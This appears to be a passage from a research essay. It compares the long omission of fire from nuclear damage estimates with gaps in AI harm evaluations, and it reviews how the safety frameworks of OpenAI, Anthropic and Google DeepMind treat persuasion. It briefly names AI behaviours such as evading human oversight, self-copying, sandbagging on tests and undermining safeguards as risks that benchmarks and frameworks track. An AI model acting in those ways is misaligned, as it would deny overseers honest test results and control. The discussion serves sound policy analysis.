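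It grows faster. Blast distances follow the cube-root rule, but heat radiates outward over the surface of a sphere, so the distance for a given amount of heat increases with the square root of the yield, before the air absorbs some of it. If Y is the yield and R the distance, the heat on each square centimeter is proportional to Y/R². At a fixed overpressure, R is proportional to Y^(1/3), and therefore:

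heat at a fixed overpressure ∝ Y / Y^(2/3) = Y^(1/3)

The 5-psi zone in Hiroshima received 12 to 13 calories of heat per square centimeter. Heat in that zone increases with the cube root of a weapon's yield, and one megaton is 80 times the 12.5 kilotons that Postol used for Hiroshima. The 5-psi zone of a one-megaton weapon should therefore receive about 4.3 times as much heat, or 54 calories per square centimeter. Postol's figure, which allows for absorption in the air, is 45, enough to immediately ignite almost any household material facing the fireball.

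Postol assumed a baseline fire radius of about 7.5 miles for a one-megaton explosion in good visibility. At that distance, the blast pressure would be only 2 psi and the heat 10 calories per square centimeter. The fire would cover about 175 square miles, 40 times the area that burned in Hiroshima. To estimate deaths, Postol used what he called a very crude "cookie cutter" model, in which everyone inside the fire dies and everyone outside it survives the fire. The table gives his results for attacks on the United States.

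| Attack | Assumption about deaths | Deaths, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 one-megaton weapons on the 100 largest city centers | Hiroshima rates scaled by blast | 14 to 15 |
| Same attack | Fire kills everyone within 6 to 8 miles | 36 to 56 |
| Same attack | Fire kills only people the blast has injured | 27 to 33 |
| 101 one-megaton weapons on military factories | Fire kills everyone within 6 to 8 miles | 25 to 37 |
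| 101 weapons of 500 kilotons on the same factories | Fire radius reduced for yield | 23 |
| 101 weapons of 100 kilotons on the same factories | Fire radius reduced for yield | about 8 |

The fourth row matters most for policy. Postol's estimate for an attack on factories is about twice the official-style estimate for an attack aimed directly at city centers, yet an official who has read only blast-based figures might consider the factory attack a limited option.

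Postol himself called these numbers speculative. His assumption that no one escapes is pessimistic. In Hamburg, where the fire took about three hours to reach full force, hundreds of thousands of people may have got away early, and Postol could find no clear figures on survival inside the fire. The assumption fits a 100-kiloton weapon even less well, because the fire radius would be under 3 miles and more people could walk out. Postol also relied on calculations by Small, Brode and David Larson for conditions inside the fire, so his estimate isn't independent support for Brode and Small. They found that the average air temperature would exceed the boiling point of water even in a lightly built-up city, which answers the objection about fuel, but only if their model is right.

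The estimate is still useful because Postol worked out how wrong it would have to be for fire to make little difference to the number of dead. An error of 10 to 15% in the fire radius changes that number by 20 to 30%. The radius would have to shrink from 6 miles to a little over 4, and most people about 4 miles out, where the flash sets living rooms on fire, would have to survive. Postol was applying break-even analysis to a harm that the government had called impossible to estimate. His analysis makes the blast-only estimate hard to defend, even for a reader who rejects every figure in the table.

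### "Fire is gravy"

Brode's group spent the rest of the 1980s making the physics usable for planners. The Nautilus Institute lists a 1989 report whose method covered ignition by the flash, fires from blast damage, and fire spread. The 1990 estimate for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times the blast radius. Postol's baseline of 7.5 miles, a little under twice the 5-psi distance, is close to the low end of that range. A later report expressed fire damage in the terms of the Vulnerability Number system, so that a target could have a rating for fire as well as blast. The report included 288 examples and a computer program.

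The planning staff never adopted it. In the early 1990s, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the staff's deputy director, canceled further research on fire. According to Burr, Colley thought that fire was unpredictable and that war planners didn't need a combined rating. "To my mind, fire is gravy," Colley said. "Whatever you can get from fire just makes everything worse." He added that there was no particular need to measure it because "it's just there."

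Colley, like the planners of 1961, was right to ignore fire if the purpose was to be sure of destroying a target, because fire could only add to the damage. Engineers who want a margin of safety leave out helpful effects for the same reason.

However, the two halves of his argument are hard to reconcile. If fire reliably "makes everything worse", planners can predict that it will add some damage, and it would be useful to estimate the minimum. A low figure that the actual damage would almost always exceed would have kept the planner's margin of safety and still been better than counting fire damage as zero.

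The larger problem, as in 1961, was that the same damage estimates were also used to set the number of weapons and predict civilian deaths, and counting fire damage as zero was not cautious for those purposes. The number of weapons was a pressing question in the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and both sides were cutting their arsenals. Frankel and colleagues note that counting effects such as fire might support smaller arsenals. The staff could have kept two sets of figures, leaving fire out when the aim was to be sure of destroying a target and including it when the aim was to spare people or decide how many weapons were needed. Brode's method was meant for targeting, but Postol had shown that even a crude fire radius was enough for a rough estimate of deaths.

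Cost is a weak excuse for leaving fire out of the damage estimates. Frankel and colleagues estimate that all research on nuclear weapons effects cost less than 0.5% of what the United States spent on its nuclear forces. In 1960, fire research might have saved much of the money that went to those forces, but by the time of Colley's decision most of it had already been spent.

### Why planners left fire out for so long

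Eden's book started an argument in *Physics Today* in 2005 about why fire was left out of damage estimates. Zimmerman argued in his review that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires during World War II and the early Cold War, and that such methods appeared only in the 1980s. He attributed the omission to overworked officials and institutional inertia rather than a plot. He also defended some of that inertia because it protects science from unproven theories.

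Eden replied with the letter that rejected both conspiracy and organizational interests as explanations. On the central point, the two are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, since Zimmerman's inertia is close to Eden's organizational frame. They disagree about whether the missing method excuses the planners. Brode sided with Eden but admitted that he was not disinterested, since the book draws heavily on his work. Both trace the missing method to the decision to focus research on blast.

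Zimmerman's explanation also doesn't account for the cancellation, because it covers only the years before Brode had a method. Frankel and colleagues offer a reason, writing that several efforts to build a fire-prediction tool for military planning "were all judged failures" and that planners couldn't rely on the tools to estimate the effects on particular targets. This is the best evidence for Colley's side, and it conflicts with Burr's account, in which Brode was winning support until the funding ended. Frankel and colleagues don't explain what the tools got wrong or who judged them, so their claim is hard to check.

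They add, however, that even if nobody can predict the fire at a given building, analysts may still be able to make a statistically meaningful estimate of what fire adds to the total destruction. The example of the 400 blocks illustrates a similar point. The fire tools may have failed the test that mattered to a targeting officer but still have been good enough for estimating deaths or deciding the size of the arsenal.

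Incentives alone don't explain why fire was left out of the damage estimates, because they pointed both ways. Frankel and colleagues point out that the nuclear weapons community had a reason to count fire, since every weapon would then look more effective. Zimmerman unintentionally supports this when he says that each weapon was precious until the 1970s and had to be used as effectively as possible. Planners short of weapons should have wanted to count fire. But an organization that wants a bigger budget or bigger bombs gains from leaving fire out, because each weapon then looks weaker.

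Captain Morse's short 1957 letter about the suppressed "bonus" study deserves more weight than its length suggests. Morse wrote that the side effects of megaton weapons could be as great as the primary damage or greater. The study argued for smaller weapons, which threatened the Air Force's preference for large ones. Burr thinks the study may have been a forerunner of Project Budapest, an Army and Navy critique of Air Force planning that reached the Joint Chiefs that August. If so, the study came out of a dispute between the services, and the people who wrote it had interests too.

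Since the study may not have covered fire, the letter doesn't overturn Eden's explanation that habit kept people with nothing to hide from producing an estimate during decades of routine work. But it does make Eden's rejection of interests as a cause look too sweeping, because habit is a poor explanation for destroying every copy of an estimate. There is no similar evidence for the 1990s, though the planning staff's records on the decision were still classified when Burr wrote in 2004. Colley's stated reasons sound sincere.

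The Pentagon's handling of other neglected effects gives a further clue to why fire was left out. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics over thousands of square miles. The Pentagon tried several times to predict the damage to specific enemy targets but eventually treated it, like fire, as what Frankel and colleagues call a "bonus effect". Yet over two decades it spent heavily on exposing its own equipment to simulated pulses to find the level at which each system failed. Dust is a similar case. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over Indonesia and lost power in all four engines. The Defense Nuclear Agency realized that American bombers might meet similar clouds after a nuclear strike, warned the Strategic Air Command, and began several years of engine research.

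Both effects were hard to quantify, but the military measured them when its own bombers and electronics were at risk. It made no comparable effort to find out what an electromagnetic pulse would do to civilian power grids. These examples suggest that fire was considered "too hard to measure" partly because of a lack of interest in measuring it, though they don't prove that fire would have been easy to predict.

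### Fire prediction since 2000

Official interest in fire continued after Colley. Burr reports that the Pentagon seemed more receptive in the late 1990s, though the details were classified. In August 2000 Brode completed a *Nuclear Fire MetaGuide* for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the successor to the agency that had paid for his earlier work. In September 2004 he reviewed nuclear fire damage at an agency workshop in Albuquerque. The Nautilus Institute lists a short paper about fire and the workshop that he sent Eden the next month. Its subtitle, "You Can't Get There from Here", suggests he had not won the argument. In 2015, Frankel and colleagues still named fire among the effects that traditional military assessments omit.

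The 2025 National Academies study considered fire because smoke from burning cities could cool the climate, and Congress had asked how nuclear war would affect the environment in the weeks to decades afterward. Many of the committee's findings support the skeptics. Fire-spread models often predict poorly, especially in cities, where researchers lack data on what there is to burn. It is still unclear how rubble burns, or how often the blast wave puts out fires lit by the flash. One set of simulations produced a much more intense fire when the researchers left out the rubble. The committee placed fire and its emissions among the most uncertain steps from explosion to social collapse.

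Even the amount of fuel in American cities is in dispute. A 1991 survey, which included the open ground between buildings in its average, put residential areas at 13 kilograms per square meter. A 2021 study puts residential land at 46. The old threshold for a firestorm was 39, so one would be possible in most neighborhoods by the 2021 figure but not by the 1991 figure.

The committee also criticized many climate studies for assuming that every detonation would cause a mass fire, which it considered unlikely. But its evidence counts against the war planners' approach too, which in effect set the probability of a mass fire at zero. The committee expects nuclear explosions to start large fires, and it points out that where a firestorm can't form, a wind-driven fire front can develop more easily. The type of fire greatly affects how high the smoke rises, but it makes less difference to the damage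 to buildings in the fire's path.

So Brode and Small were probably too confident in 1983 when they put fire on a level with blast, at least for a particular building in a particular city. Research could narrow most of the remaining gaps. The National Academies recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US warheads, coordinate the mapping of what would burn in cities, and called for better fire models and more experiments.

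## Which harms AI tests and company reports cover

Researchers have no definitive record of AI harms against which to check what AI tests leave out, so they compare the tests with news reports of AI systems that caused harm, lists of risks that experts have proposed, and legal requirements. Several research groups have made such comparisons since 2025. They found many of the same gaps, but each of these sources has its own bias.

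### What developers warn about and what goes wrong

The largest comparison covers model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model and its limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 64,116 cards had a section about risks, and in most of those the developer had left the website's template blank. About 2% of all cards described an actual risk.

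Those cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, counting repeats. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extract the mentions and sort them into seven categories. It classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if GPT-4o chose it at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks, GPT-4o agreed with human coders 84% of the time.

The team then compared the developers' warnings with two public collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, so it reflects what researchers worry about. The AI Incident Database records what has gone wrong. It held 869 incidents by January 2025, based on news reports that contributors submit and volunteer editors review.

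| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Harm to society, the economy or the environment | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

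Rao and colleagues conclude that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents, and that developers and researchers both pay them too little attention. Together the two categories account for 35% of incidents, 14% of developers' warnings and 23% of the researchers' list. They are the largest share only when combined, because bias and toxic content make up 27% of incidents. Most of the malicious use was fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which account for 15% of all incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfakes (fake videos made with AI) to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

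The finding is much stronger for developers than for researchers. Malicious use's share of incidents is more than five times its share of developers' warnings. For researchers, the gap is only five percentage points, and some of it may arise because people labeled the researchers' risks while GPT-4o labeled the incidents. When the team had GPT-4o label the researchers' 967 risks, it put 32 under malicious use that people had put elsewhere. If it did this at the same rate with incidents, and errors in the other direction didn't offset it, that would account for about three of the five points.

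According to the paper, this is because these harms depend on how people use a model, which is hard for researchers to predict and even harder for developers. The card for one text-to-video model warns that it "outputs realistic faces". Deepfake scams need that ability, but the warning is too vague to help anyone prevent them.

Fraud is probably left out because no one is responsible for reporting it. The developer writes the documentation, which covers the model rather than its misuse by others. Difficulty of measurement explains little, since fraud losses come in dollars and are easier to quantify than most of the harms on the researchers' list.

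### Measures that stop short of the harm

A warning about a harm on a model card doesn't commit anyone to measuring it. For *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) searched computing research, mostly from 2017 to August 2023, for ways to check whether an AI system follows ethical principles. They found 791 measures in 257 papers. Two researchers coded the first 100 separately, settled their differences, then worked through the rest together.

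Fairness accounts for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. Seven other principles, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability, together account for about a tenth. More than half of the measures assess the model, while a quarter assess how the system and its user interact.

The review distinguishes hazards from harms. One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A high score indicates a hazard, but it doesn't measure the harm, which is what happens to people who read those sentences. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with a criterion for telling a good result from a bad one.

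Totals by type of harm can also make coverage look better than it is. The review assigns 205 measures, or 26%, to "social system" harms, a category that includes damage to politics, culture and the economy. But about two-thirds of these are transparency measures, such as how faithfully an explanation reflects what the model did. Others measure energy use and emissions, and none measures political, cultural or socioeconomic harm. The researchers also found no measure of violence that technology makes easier.

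The review's coverage ended before most tests of today's chatbots existed, so some of these gaps may have closed. For a more recent period, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They checked each for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

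Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was shrinking. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly, since anyone with access to a model can test for these. They can't assess energy use, costs or working conditions, because only the developer has the records. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless they help a product win customers or a rule requires them.

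A content moderator's distress may be hard to quantify, but developers could report the moderator's wage and the electricity bill for a training run more easily than they could estimate the chance of a biological attack. The omission of these figures is some of the clearest evidence that harms aren't always left out because they are hard to measure.

Reuel and colleagues' study of neglected social effects also left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, which are some of the broadest. It excluded them because they depend on how people use a model and its developer often can't assess them in advance. That is a fair limit for a study of developers' reports.

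### The short list in company safety frameworks

Safety frameworks matter more than model cards because they tie test results to release decisions. Bengio and colleagues list the risks that twelve companies' frameworks covered around the end of 2025. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, at least ten cover cyberattacks, and nine cover loss of control, autonomous operation or the automation of AI research. Three cover manipulation, two cover unlawful discrimination, and one covers child sexual exploitation.

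Bengio and colleagues point out that the frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without the subject's consent. People already use AI to make such images, whereas the disasters the frameworks prepare for haven't happened. The harm from these images is well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

A company that wrote its framework for catastrophes may deal with other harms in its usage policy. Many developers publish such policies and can enforce them by closing accounts. But a usage policy restricts what customers may do. It doesn't require the company to test for a harm before releasing a model or to hold the model back if the test goes badly, so the harm still counts as zero in the release decision.

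Capability thresholds are also a poor fit for violations of fundamental rights, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Whether a model violates somebody's rights depends largely on who uses it and for what.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the same twelve companies. The researchers, from SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

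Companies got some of their lowest marks for finding unknown risks. To score well, a company would have to commit to an open-ended search for dangers not on its list, for example by letting a red team explore without a fixed target. Every company scored 0 or 10%, and 10% means that the framework barely mentions the idea. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggest that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". No framework describes a process for finding a new kind of risk.

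Most companies don't explain why they left a risk out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining this. OpenAI publishes five criteria for including a risk, one of which is measurability, but Stelling and colleagues found that the company doesn't explain why the risks it excluded don't meet them.

Cohere is more explicit. It excludes nuclear and radiological risks, autonomy and self-replication because it considers research on them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". The target planners of 1961 gave much the same reason for leaving out fire, and it doesn't justify counting the harm as zero in either case. But because Cohere put its reason in writing, others can dispute it or try to produce the missing research.

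Cohere's framework ranked last, but it is one of two that cover discrimination and the only one that names child sexual exploitation. The scorers suggest that frameworks cover four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and AI research done by AI. Discrimination isn't among them, so a high score is little evidence that a framework covers everyday harms.

The scores are also based on companies' documents, which may differ from what the companies do. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the scorers gave no credit for practices outside the frameworks. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. These limitations cast little doubt on the marks for unknown risks, since all twelve companies did badly and the scorers published their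 reasons for each mark.

### Few benchmarks look for surprises

Public benchmarks could fill some of the gaps in company frameworks, since anyone can write one. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how much the designers already knew about the risk. In 170 of them (81%), the designers had picked a known risk and a fixed way to trigger it, such as a list of prompts that have tricked models into breaking their rules. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of a known risk. Five tested for problems that are well known in other areas of machine learning but that safety testers usually ignore, such as a model's tendency to fail on data unlike its training data.

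Only two of the evaluations looked for problems that nobody had predicted. In one, researchers had a language model write the tests and found new kinds of failure. The other put several models together, which can reveal behavior such as herding, where the models follow one another. Such searches can't show how much they missed, but both found something, so these tests are not rare because they are impossible.

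Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model answers a single message, so the test can't detect manipulation that takes a whole conversation.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) matched 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They used a language model to do the matching and checked its results against 597 questions that human experts had labeled.

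On average, 62% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31% tested whether it performs reliably. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

The choice of benchmarks made the zero likely. About 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects that was not designed to detect an AI system escaping control. The study also left out the tests that companies run themselves. By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveys tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, and rates coverage of autonomy and control risks as moderate to high.

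These results are compatible because specialized tests for loss of control exist but aren't among the six general benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues took mostly from companies' reports. Someone who reads only a model's scores on those benchmarks won't learn anything about loss of control.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public website that sorts benchmark results by the EU's risk categories and shows which tests each score is based on. The website can show that a category has little evidence, but someone still has to write the missing tests.

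### Coverage by type of harm

The table brings these results together. "Good" means that many tests or policies address the harm, whether or not they predict it well.

| Harm | Coverage | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or unreliable answers | Good | On average, 93% of relevant questions in six public benchmarks | Prandi and colleagues |
| Unfair treatment of groups | Good | 46% of 791 ethics measures concern fairness | Rismani and colleagues |
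| Biological or chemical weapons | Good | Named in 11 of 12 company frameworks | Bengio and colleagues |
| Privacy and data risks from AI agents | Good | Survey rates benchmark coverage as high | *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* |
| Evading human oversight | Mixed | No questions in six public benchmarks, though specialized agent tests exist | Prandi and colleagues |
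| Harms that take a long conversation | Thin | 143 of 210 safety benchmarks use single messages | Yu and colleagues |
| Manipulation | Thin | Named in 3 of 12 company frameworks | Bengio and colleagues |
| Fraud and other malicious use | Thin | 4% of developers' warnings but 22% of incidents | Rao and colleagues |
| Surveillance and sexual images made without consent | Thin | Less emphasis in company frameworks | Bengio and colleagues |
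| Environmental costs | Thin | Developers' reporting is declining | Reuel and colleagues |
| Political, cultural and socioeconomic harm | None found | None of 791 ethics measures | Rismani and colleagues |
| New kinds of harm | Almost none | No framework scores above 10% for looking | Stelling and colleagues |

Most of the well-covered harms suit a quick test, in which one model gives one answer and the tester knows what a good answer looks like. Biological weapons are the exception. Companies have only indirect evidence about the danger, but they test for it anyway because they consider it so severe. The Pentagon took a similar approach when it studied what an electromagnetic pulse would do to its own equipment. A company that accepts rough evidence about biological weapons can't consistently leave out another harm only because the evidence would be rough.

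### Why incident counts and risk lists mislead

All these studies measure coverage against a record of what matters, and those records are incomplete too. The AI Incident Database depends on people choosing to report incidents, usually after a journalist has written about them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that reported events may be those that attracted the most attention, rather than the most likely or most severe.

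Uneven news coverage can reverse a ranking of harms. Suppose one in 1,000 deepfake scams gets into the news, but only one in 100,000 wrongful refusals of a housing benefit does. If there were 100,000 scams and a million refusals, a database built from news reports would list 100 scams and 10 refusals. Scams would look ten times as common as refusals when they were actually a tenth as common.

News coverage favors events with a date, a victim and somebody to blame, such as scams, over harms with none of these, such as a slow loss of skill across a whole profession. This probably helps explain why harms to society, the economy and the environment make up 18% of the researchers' list but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues also make this point and regard the researchers' concern as forward-looking.

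The database also counts every incident, whatever its size, as one in its category. A warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers counts as one incident, and so does an image search for chief executives in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll, after 11 rows of men.

Incident databases can't include disasters that haven't happened, so they are a poor guide to preparing for rare catastrophes. A company that set its priorities by recorded incidents alone would stop testing for biological weapons and spend the money on testing for fraud.

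Lists of risks can include things that haven't happened, but they don't measure how large each risk is. An entry about human extinction and an entry about wasted computing power each count once. If an author splits one risk into three, its category gains two entries although the danger hasn't changed. A risk that appears in many of the 43 frameworks can also count many times. So the 18% shows how much has been written about harm to society, not that category's share of the danger. Ziosi and colleagues add that a long list can give a false impression of completeness.

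The researchers' list and the incident database are still useful together because their errors differ. Malicious use ranks high in both, so its near-absence from developers' warnings is probably not explained by what journalists choose to cover. The evidence on political and economic harm is weaker because such harm ranks high only on the researchers' list. But the incident database would be expected to miss this kind of harm, so the low count there is no reason to leave it out of tests.

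To estimate the size of a harm, Yu and colleagues suggest combining a model's failure rate on a benchmark with an estimate of how often the same situation comes up in real use. If a model gives harmful advice in 2% of tests on some subject, and people ask about that subject a million times a year, a first estimate is 20,000 harmful answers a year, or 200,000 if they ask ten million times. In the paper's calculations, the estimated risk differed about tenfold between systems with similar benchmark scores. AI companies hold most of the data on how people use their models, and Bengio and colleagues note that better access to it would help outsiders judge which safeguards work.

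## Persuasion in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Few company safety frameworks cover manipulation. OpenAI began tracking it as "persuasion" in December 2023 but dropped it in April 2025. A month later, Anthropic issued a policy that mentioned persuasion only in a footnote. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The three companies could draw on much the same evidence, so comparing their decisions helps show how much the difficulty of measuring persuasion influenced them.

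### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI worried about persuasion largely because changing people's minds usually takes a lot of human work, such as one-to-one conversations or a polished podcast, which an equally persuasive model could do for almost nothing. It therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

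| Level | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
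| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling nations and extracting secrets |

OpenAI promised to release only models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any model that scored Critical. Persuasion risk therefore counted in the release decision in the same way as biological weapons risk.

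The two lower levels can be tested by experiment. Researchers can ask people their opinion on an issue, give half of them an op-ed and the other half a text by the model, and then ask again. A High rating, which would have blocked a release, is much harder to test for. Researchers can't recruit a sample of people who change whole countries, and such people work partly through followers and news coverage that a laboratory can't reproduce. OpenAI called its levels from Medium upward speculative in every category.

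### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI replaced this version on April 15, 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria, all of which a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category. A Tracked Category is a risk area that OpenAI measures at each covered release and ties to required safeguards.

| Criterion | OpenAI's requirement | Harms it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
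| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the AI ability to a severe harm | Dangers nobody has thought of yet |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Harms that depend mostly on who uses a model and how |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Damage to elections, privacy or dignity, and harm to smaller groups |
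| Net new | Without frontier AI, the tools of 2021 couldn't produce the outcome at that scale, for that actor or at that cost | Harms that AI makes only somewhat more common |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Slow harms that society could still correct, such as a gradual loss of skill |

Each criterion looks reasonable alone, but together they exclude many risks. If 80% of candidate risks met each criterion, independently of the others, only about a third would meet all five.

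The severity criterion excludes harms that can't be counted in deaths or money, as well as harms that are too small. If a foreign government used AI to swing a national election, most people would call the damage severe, but it would have no death toll or agreed monetary value. A harm can meet the novelty criterion just because AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, so cheap, personalized persuasion of millions of people would probably qualify.

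A risk can meet OpenAI's measurability criterion without an estimate of the harm itself. OpenAI only has to be able to build a test of an ability that closely tracks the potential for harm, so the lack of such a test today isn't enough to exclude a risk.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's most general objection is to the plausibility criterion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argued that a company can't defend itself only against dangers it can describe in detail. He noted that the new version no longer mentioned "unknown unknowns", which OpenAI had promised in 2023 to keep searching for. OpenAI can still revise the framework once a new danger becomes known, but by then it may be too late to prepare.

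### Nuclear risk moves to a research list

OpenAI also lists Research Categories, which are abilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The list covers long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these (accounts of who could cause the harm and how), work on better tests, and publish summaries where it can.

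Nuclear and radiological weapons had been part of a tracked category in 2023. OpenAI explained the demotion by arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information, which makes up much of the necessary knowledge. It added that building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialized equipment. Secrecy makes the risk hard for OpenAI to measure, while the shortage of fissile material lowers the risk, and OpenAI gave no figure for either.

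Still, the treatment of nuclear risk is fairly easy to defend. Government experts can study the part of the risk that OpenAI can't, and the company said it would consult them. It also continued to test whether its models refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Mowshowitz accepted the demotion because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four weapons threats. But nuclear risk no longer has a threshold that could stop a release.

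### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was on neither list. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In the framework itself, OpenAI said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and mentioned its work on a technical standard and on state bills about tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

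OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for inclusion, but did not say which criterion they failed. It was most likely severity, since the same sentence refers to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, however, could find only one technical ground for the exclusion, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* defended the decision partly on the grounds that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

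Measurability probably explains only a small part of OpenAI's decision. The company had just created a list for dangers that need more research before they can be measured rigorously, and it included nuclear weapons. If difficulty of measurement had been the only problem with persuasion, it would have belonged on the same list. Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would now stop assessing models for persuasion before release, which implies that it had been doing so.

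The treatment of AI self-improvement supports the same conclusion, because OpenAI was evidently willing to rely on a rough judgment for a risk it wanted to track. It made self-improvement a Tracked Category in the same revision, although it described the possible consequences as hard to predict. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Comparing a model's text with an op-ed is a much simpler test.

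Severity is a better explanation, but OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of how much damage a very persuasive model could do. In 2023 it believed such a model could dramatically affect elections, and in 2025 it offered no evidence against this. Its argument about societal solutions is partly right, since no company can teach a whole population to recognize propaganda. But only the company can decide whether to release its model.

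Some critics suspected that assessing persuasion risk had become inconvenient. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked Goldman and Kahn whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems seem to approach it. The timing is a warning sign, but the charge remains a suspicion because neither critic pointed to a test result that put an OpenAI model near the High level.

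### Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14, left persuasion out of its commitments. In a footnote, Anthropic recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but called the ability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments" and said it was consulting experts.

Anthropic's explanation is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because readers can later check whether understanding has improved. It is also harder to reconcile with the rest of the policy. Anthropic kept a separate list of abilities that could pose serious risks but for which it didn't yet know the right threshold or safeguards. Persuasion closely fits that description, but the only ability on the list was cyber operations, for which Anthropic promised to consult experts, run specialized tests and record the important results. It also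 consulted experts on persuasion, but did not promise to test for it.

The footnote also links to Anthropic's research on measuring how persuasive its models are. The company could therefore measure persuasion to some extent, but it seems to have lacked a way to decide how much persuasion is dangerous and what to do when a model reaches that point. Those questions are harder to answer than whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but Anthropic had the same gap with cyberattacks and committed to testing for them anyway.

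### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind set a threshold for harmful manipulation despite these difficulties. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" over the course of interactions with the model in specified high-stakes situations. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale.

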